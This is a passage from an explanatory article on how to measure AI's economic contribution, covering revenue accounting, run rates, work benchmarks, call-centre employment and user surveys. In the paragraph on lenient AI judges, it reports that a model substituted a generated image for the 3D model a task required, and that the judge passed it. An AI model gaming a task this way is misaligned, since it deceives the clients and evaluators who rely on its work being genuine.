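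Adjusted for quality, Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP grows from $42 billion in 2023 to $31 trillion in 2025, at 2023 prices. That is about the size of the American economy, so the figure is useful as an index of capability but not as a measure of income. They calculate that if all the quality gains had passed straight into final products, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They call this an upper bound, and it is probably far above the true effect, since a retailer doesn't sell twice as many coats because its support AI scores twice as high on a test. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, though he wrote the paper in his academic roles.

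Many economists doubt that such errors matter for the headline figures. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) and Syverson (2017) examined the same complaint about the internet and found that the mismeasurement was real but too small to explain the slowdown in productivity. Korinek and McKelvey accept this and don't claim that today's errors in measuring AI are large enough to affect GDP materially.

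If American businesses had bought all $72 billion of AI services sold in 2025, and statisticians had wrongly counted all of it as running costs instead of investment, measured GDP would have been about 0.24% too low. If that spending had doubled during the year, measured growth would have been about 0.1 percentage points too low. These assumptions are extreme, so the true error was almost certainly smaller. But Anthropic alone had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If yearly spending reached $300 billion, the same rough calculation would give an error of up to 1% of GDP, which would be worth correcting.

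Korinek and McKelvey expect AI to differ from the internet because it can replace workers, whereas earlier technologies mostly helped them. That would make AI a larger part of the economy, but measurement errors wouldn't necessarily grow in proportion. When the retailer replaced its whole support team, statisticians could still measure its output correctly from the quantities and prices of the goods it sold. The errors become serious where the final product is hard to count, as in health care, education and legal advice. Coyle and Poquiz note that governments often value public services at what they cost, so if AI lets a hospital treat the same patients for less money, the hospital's measured output can fall.

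### What statistical offices plan

The 2025 rules should make some AI easier to find. The United Nations' *Results of the global consultation on guidance note DZ.7* sets out a proposal to show AI as a separate item within a class called "Computer Software and Artificial Intelligence". Because the item counts as investment, it would include a model a company owns but exclude resolutions it buys. An OECD working paper, *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), estimates what EU countries invest in AI, including skills, research, data and equipment. Like the UN proposal, it covers spending to build capacity rather than purchases of finished work.

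The ONS is developing a thematic account, which regroups existing figures around one subject without changing GDP. It has identified product categories relevant to AI but says it still has to work out who owns the assets and which country they belong to. BEA compiles similar accounts for tourism and the digital economy. Highfill and colleagues outlined one for AI in 2025, but warned that a new account often takes years and needs its own funding. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) estimates AI's effects indirectly because the American accounts still have no line for it.

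The Brookings article suggests a quicker measure. Model developers already count the tokens they process, so they could report the totals by industry and region, converted to a common unit. Statisticians would soon know where companies use AI most, but not how much work it does, because a vendor that used twice as many tokens to write the same email would seem to have doubled its activity. The article's other proposal, to add a category for AI services to the inputs that each industry buys, would be slower but closer to what the retailer example requires. Coyle and Poquiz also want agencies to begin by collecting data on firms' purchases of AI services. Such a survey would be much more useful if agencies also asked whether the supplier is abroad and whether the work was previously done by employees, by an outside firm or not at all.

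Payment by result could make the statisticians' job easier, because an invoice for resolutions shows both a quantity and a price, while an invoice for seats doesn't show how many problems the software helped to solve. Statistical agencies could collect these figures from vendors, as they do for other services, but they would first need their own definition of a resolution. When Zendesk made its unverified resolutions free in May 2026, for example, an index of the average price per AI-handled conversation could have fallen without any change in the work. An agency could avoid this by counting only problems that the customer doesn't raise again within a set period, such as a week, regardless of how each vendor's contract defines a resolution.

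## What sales, usage and task tests say about AI's economic effects

Official statistics don't separately count the AI work that companies buy, so people judge AI's economic effects from AI companies' revenue, the tokens that models process, scores on tests of professional work, job numbers in call centres and surveys of what users think AI is worth. None of these measures how much work AI has done and what it was worth. When AI companies sell finished work instead of software, some of these figures become more useful and others less useful.

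### Revenue and the work it replaces

If the retailer pays $0.99 for an AI resolution that would have cost $6 with an employee, AI revenue understates the labor cost saved by about five-sixths. But some shoppers ask the AI questions they would otherwise have looked up on a help page. Resolving one of these also adds $0.99 to revenue without replacing any employee's work. The shopper may still value the quick answer, and neither revenue nor labor cost saved includes that value.

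Over many resolutions, the two errors cancel out if 16.5% of them (0.99 ÷ 6) replaced an employee's work.

| Share of 1,000 resolutions that replaced an employee's work | Revenue | Employee cost avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $990 | $4,800 |
| 16.5% | $990 | $990 |
| 5% | $990 | $300 |

Payment by result helps a little with measurement, because revenue divided by price gives the number of tasks billed. But if competition cuts the price per resolution from $0.99 to $0.50 and the number of resolutions rises by half, revenue falls by 24% even though AI is doing more work.

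### One dollar, several sales

Adding up the revenue of all AI companies counts some money more than once. Suppose the retailer pays an application company $1.00, and the application company pays $0.30 of that to a model developer for tokens. If the developer spends 58% of its revenue on computing, as Anthropic did in the third quarter according to Sacra, it pays a cloud provider $0.17. For simplicity, this example assumes the cloud provider buys nothing.

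| | Sales | Bought from the next company | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application company | $1.00 | $0.30 | $0.70 |
| Model developer | $0.30 | $0.17 | $0.13 |
| Cloud provider | $0.17 | | $0.17 |
| Total | $1.47 | | $1.00 |

The three companies report a total of $1.47 in sales, although the retailer spent only $1. If the application company switches to a more expensive model and pays $0.60 for tokens, total sales rise to $1.95. "AI revenue" has then grown by about a third, even though the retailer spends the same amount and gets the same number of emails answered.

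Total sales can also fall even when customers spend the same amount. If the application company trains its own model, as Intercom did, and pays the cloud provider $0.17 directly, the total drops to $1.17. An analyst can avoid both errors by counting only what customers outside the AI industry pay, or by summing each company's value added, as GDP does.

### Gross revenue, net revenue and run rates

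When a developer sells through a cloud company, it can report the customer's full payment as revenue (gross) or only the part it receives (net). The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* describes how the two largest developers report these sales.

| What the customer buys for $100 | Revenue the developer reports |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models, directly | $100, although OpenAI then pays Microsoft $20 |
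| OpenAI's models, through Microsoft's cloud | $20 |
| Anthropic's models, directly | $100 |
| Anthropic's models, through a cloud company | $100, with the cloud company's share recorded as a sales cost |

The same $100 purchase can therefore add five times as much to one developer's revenue as to the other's. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) says the choice of accounting method depends on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself to be that company. Accountants can reach different conclusions about similar businesses, so neither method is necessarily wrong.

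Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* reports that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, accused Anthropic in an internal memo of overstating its revenue this way. OpenAI is a rival with its own shares to sell, and the effect on revenue looks modest. On the 2025 figures given earlier, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud providers, which kept about 16% of that portion, so net reporting would have lowered total revenue by about 7.5%. At the $47 billion annual rate that Fortune (2026) reported for May, the reduction would be about $3.5 billion. Axios also concludes that accounting can't explain the whole $25 billion gap between the two companies.

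The $47 billion is a run rate, a short period's revenue scaled up to a year. According to The Decoder, both companies multiply four weeks of revenue by 13, and Anthropic adds monthly subscription revenue multiplied by 12. This works reasonably well for subscriptions, which change slowly, but badly for finished tasks whose number depends on the season. For example, a support vendor might resolve 1.5 million problems in an ordinary four weeks and 3 million in the four weeks before Christmas, at $0.99 each. Its December run rate would be $38.6 million, but if the other 12 periods were ordinary, its revenue for the year would be only $20.8 million.

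### Tokens and other measures of use

Token counts are a poor measure of work, just as they are a poor unit of price. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that token use by AI agents inside the company rose about 22-fold in six months, though OpenAI cautions that such figures don't measure research progress on their own. The same announcement says GPT-5.6 Sol beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a computer-use test while producing 85% fewer tokens. A customer who switched from Opus 4.8 to Sol for that kind of work would get more done, but their token count would fall sharply.

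Payment by result makes this problem worse, because the vendor pays for its own tokens and may well use fewer as its product improves.

Anthropic publishes the Anthropic Economic Index to describe what people use Claude for. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer questions about anonymised conversations from November 2025. The questions covered the skills involved, the task's complexity, how much Claude did on its own, whether it succeeded, and whether the conversation was for work, education or personal use. In June, Anthropic (2026) began sampling often enough to follow use by the hour, added a label for what each conversation produced, and reported the first results from a survey of users.

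Labelling the output comes closer to counting finished work than counting tokens does. But the labels don't show whether anyone used the output or what it would have cost elsewhere, and Claude rates its own success. The index draws on Claude's own apps and on companies that connect directly to Anthropic, so it probably misses much of what customers buy through cloud providers.

Surveys of workers have a different gap because they miss AI work that employers buy from vendors. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users how much of their work AI supported. The average answer was about 20% and the median was 10%. They cite an earlier survey in which people's reported time using AI came to 1% to 7% of working hours. Neither method would count the retailer's 6,000 monthly resolutions, because the retailer bought them from a vendor and its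 employees didn't use AI to produce them. Such surveys will miss more AI activity as companies buy more finished work.

### Tests against paid professionals

Two well-known tests compare AI's work with work that people did for pay. OpenAI built GDPval from tasks, mostly research and writing, in 44 occupations. The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale, uses projects that freelancers had already sold to clients on Upwork. The next table draws on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* and on *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a comparison by Brand and Burnham (2026) for the research group Epoch AI.

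| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, which experts wrote for the test | 240 real projects |
| Usual output | Text and office files | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average time a person needs | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What counts as success | An expert prefers the AI's work to a professional's, or calls it a tie | Evaluators think a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's |
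| GPT-5.5's score | 84.9% | 6.3% |

In the last row, the same model matched or beat professionals on most tasks in the first test but failed nearly all of those in the second. The tests contain different work, so quoting either score alone would be misleading. Task length alone does not explain the gap, since the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that models' success on the freelance projects did not fall as the time people needed rose.

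The best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of projects when the test came out in 2025, and Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 15.8% in the latest results. Better test conditions probably explain some of the gain. Early evaluations had a one-hour limit, which Brand and Burnham thought understated what the models could do. The testers now allow up to 24 hours per project and have a second agent criticise the work until that agent accepts it or the budget runs out.

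The GDPval figure comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026), and newer models would probably do better. For GPT-5.6 in July, OpenAI gave only a rating on GDPval-AA, a version run by Artificial Analysis that compares models with one another. GPT-5.6 Sol's rating was 254 points above GPT-5.5's, so under the usual formula its work would win about 81% of direct comparisons between the two.

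Claude Opus 5.5 leads the November ranking in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1,866 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, is ten points behind, well within the margin of error. Such a ranking helps a buyer choose a model, but it can't show how far AI has replaced people because it includes no human work.

Brand and Burnham's main reservation is that both tests give the AI everything it needs in one clear request, while an employee has to find out what a client wants, work around company policies and respond to comments. Brand and Burnham therefore expect AI that scores well to make people spend more of their time delegating and checking work, as programmers already do, rather than eliminate whole jobs.

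### Why a pass rate is not a price

Multiplying the roughly $3 trillion a year earned in GDPval's occupations by 84.9% gives an unreliable estimate that AI can do $2.5 trillion worth of work, because it treats a sample of well-defined tasks as the whole of every job. It also values AI's work at human wages, although competition between vendors could push the price far below them. The Remote Labor Index's "dollars earned" measure also prices AI's work at human rates, because it credits an agent with whatever the client paid the freelancer.

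What a buyer would pay depends on the cost of failure as well. Suppose the buyer pays c for an attempt by the AI and r to check it, and hires a freelancer for H if the work isn't good enough. With a success rate s, the expected cost is

c + r + (1 − s)H

This is less than H only if c + r < sH. The median project in the Remote Labor Index cost $200. If Fable 5's 15.8% applied to such a project, the attempt and check together would have to cost less than $32. At the average price of $633, the limit would be $100. The Center for AI Safety capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per project, so an attempt that used the whole budget would lose the buyer money at either price.

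A buyer who pays only for accepted work isn't billed for failed attempts but still has to check them. If each check costs $10 and about 16% of attempts succeed, the buyer would spend $63 on checking for every accepted project, and so would pay the vendor at most $137 for a $200 project. If the success rate rose to 80%, checking would cost $12.50 and the limit would be $187.50. A higher success rate raises the most a buyer would pay, but competition among vendors can still lower the actual price.

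Freelance marketplaces are a useful comparison because they record actual prices. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while revenue per contract fell by 13%. Together, these figures imply that revenue rose by about 65%. Both are needed because the fall in revenue per contract could be mistaken for weakening demand, while the number of contracts alone would overstate the growth.

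OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours than other projects. This could be consistent with the fall in revenue per contract, since AI-related projects can be larger than others and still be smaller than they were a year earlier. The two sources may also define AI-related projects differently.

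Marketplace data don't include work that clients start doing themselves with a chatbot. Upwork's management told investors that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less, according to Huxiu. The data firm Vollna counted more than 2.2 million Upwork postings and found declines in 11 of 12 categories in 2025, including 32% in writing and 20% in translation. Some clients who stopped posting presumably still get their texts written using ChatGPT, but the only transaction recorded is their subscription.

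### Billed resolutions as a record of completed work

Invoices for resolved customer conversations could fill part of this gap. Fin alone resolves about 2 million conversations a week, while GDPval has 1,320 tasks. Each of these conversations is a real customer request with a price. They also involve dealing directly with clients, which the Remote Labor Index excludes.

Results from real conversations can differ greatly from test scores. In April, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on a simulated telecom support test. Fin's average resolution rate, the highest of the real-world figures quoted earlier, is 76%. The comparison is loose because the companies, models and questions differ. But real customers leave out details, want to talk to a person or ask for things the AI isn't allowed to do, and a test in which every task has a solution can't measure how often that happens.

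The main obstacle is that each vendor decides what to count. In the earlier invoice example, the same 1,000 chats contained 650 resolutions under one contract and 750 under another, and some of those resolutions were customers who had given up. The mix of questions also changes, so a retailer that starts sending harder cases to the AI may see its resolution rate fall while the AI solves more problems.

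AI judges can be too lenient. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it to match human evaluators' pass rate on older models, but it passed far too many projects by newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when people passed 8.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 had made an attractive picture with an image generator instead of rendering its own crude 3D model. Catching that required opening the 3D model in the proper software.

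A support transcript is much easier to inspect than a 3D model, so the judges that Atlassian and Zendesk use may be more accurate. But the result suggests that a judge can assess an older AI accurately and still misjudge a newer one. A vendor that updates its AI without retesting the judge could report a rise in resolutions that never took place.

Human auditors could correct the total by checking a small random sample. Suppose they follow up 400 of the 104 million billed resolutions and find that 80% of the customers got what they needed. The true number is then probably between 79 million and 87 million. That range is narrow enough to track yearly growth, provided the auditors apply the same test each time and can reach the customers who said nothing.

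### Jobs in call centres

If AI replaces paid work on a large scale, the effect should appear early in call centres, because vendors charge by result most often in customer support. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, gives official counts of 2,859,000 American customer-service representatives in 2023 and 2,753,000 in 2026, a fall of 3.7%. These counts include many workers who answer customers in shops, banks and other businesses outside the call-centre industry. The consultancy WDGC thinks the true fall may be closer to 10%.

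Some of these jobs may have moved abroad. Fortune (2026) cites research in which AI translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks AI may be having a similar effect on labour by making language less of a barrier to hiring abroad. If so, AI would eliminate jobs in rich countries both by answering calls and by helping companies move them offshore. Fortune also reports a simpler view, that AI's weaknesses will keep call centres in business.

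The number of workers depends on how many customers get in touch as well as how much work AI has taken over, so the 3.7% decline does not measure the work taken over by AI. If no work moves abroad and each worker handles as many contacts as before, the following combinations of the two all lead to the same decline.

| Change in customer contacts | Share that AI handles | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
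| None | 3.7% | −3.7% |
| +7% | 10% | −3.7% |
| −3.7% | None | −3.7% |

According to Contact Center Pipeline, the decline began in 2024, when AI was becoming more widespread, but that timing is only weak evidence that AI caused it. Other factors, such as weaker hiring after the pandemic, may have contributed, and national totals can't separate the causes. Comparing similar companies that adopted AI at different times, using records of how many contacts each received, would be much more informative.

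Employers need few layoffs, if any, to shrink by this much. Contact Center Pipeline estimates that yearly staff turnover in American contact centres is 30% to 45%, and expects employers to fill more than 750,000 vacancies a year. If the fall of 106,000 took two years, employers could have achieved it by leaving about one vacancy in 15 unfilled.

Counts of layoffs miss much of what AI may be doing in this industry. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which found that companies attributed more than 100,000 American job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. That figure leaves out jobs that employers never refilled and cuts that companies didn't explain. It may also include cuts with other causes, since investors are likely to prefer AI to falling sales as an explanation.

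On this evidence, AI may have reduced the number of American customer-service jobs, but nobody can yet say by how much. The official counts rule out a sudden collapse, even though AI now resolves most of the conversations it handles at companies served by some vendors.

### What users would accept to give AI up

Many people use chatbots for free, so sales figures leave out much of the benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate this benefit as consumer surplus, the amount by which a product's value to its users exceeds what they pay. In March 2026 they asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who refused each amount gives a demand curve.

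The average user would have wanted $124.50 a month, up from $98 in July 2025. Multiplying that by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year. An update by Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The value per user fell slightly after March, so the latest increase came from new users. For comparison, the paper estimates worldwide consumer revenue from these tools at about $14.2 billion in 2025.

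A small group accounts for much of the total. The median user wanted $11.48 in March, but 12% refused even $500. The calculation counts each of their valuations as $500, which adds $60 to the average, or almost half of it. Their true valuations could be higher, which would make the estimate too low. But people may turn down money in a survey that they would accept in a real offer, which would make the estimate too high.

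Some of the value in the estimate may also be counted already in GDP, because nearly half of the users in the sample use AI for work and what they value may be part of their employers' output. The estimate also mostly leaves out finished work that businesses buy. A shopper who is asked about giving up ChatGPT is unlikely to think of a quick answer from a retailer's AI, or of a lower price for a coat because the retailer's support costs have fallen.

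### The figures that would help most

A few numbers from vendors, collected under one definition, would remove many of these problems.

| What vendors would report | What it would correct |
|---|---|
| Tasks attempted, and tasks completed under a common definition | Differences between vendors' billing rules |
| Revenue from completed tasks, before any cloud company's share | Differences between gross and net reporting |
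| Payments to other AI companies | Double counting |
| The kind of task and the buyer's country | Changes in the mix of work, and imports |

Vendors already hold most of this information because they need it to send invoices and pay suppliers. They may object to publishing their prices, but a statistical agency could collect the figures in confidence and publish only totals.

Vendors can't report what the work replaced, because only the buyer knows who did it before. Suppose vendors report 6 million billed resolutions at $0.99 each, and 5 million of them pass the common definition. Buyers say that employees would have handled half of those 5 million at $6 each, an outside call centre would have handled a fifth at $4 each, and nobody would have handled the rest. AI replaced $19 million of human work in this case, over three times the vendors' $5.9 million in revenue. If employees would have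 handled only a quarter, and the other quarter would have gone unanswered, the figure falls to $11.5 million. Even a small survey of buyers would therefore improve the estimate more than a perfect count of tokens.
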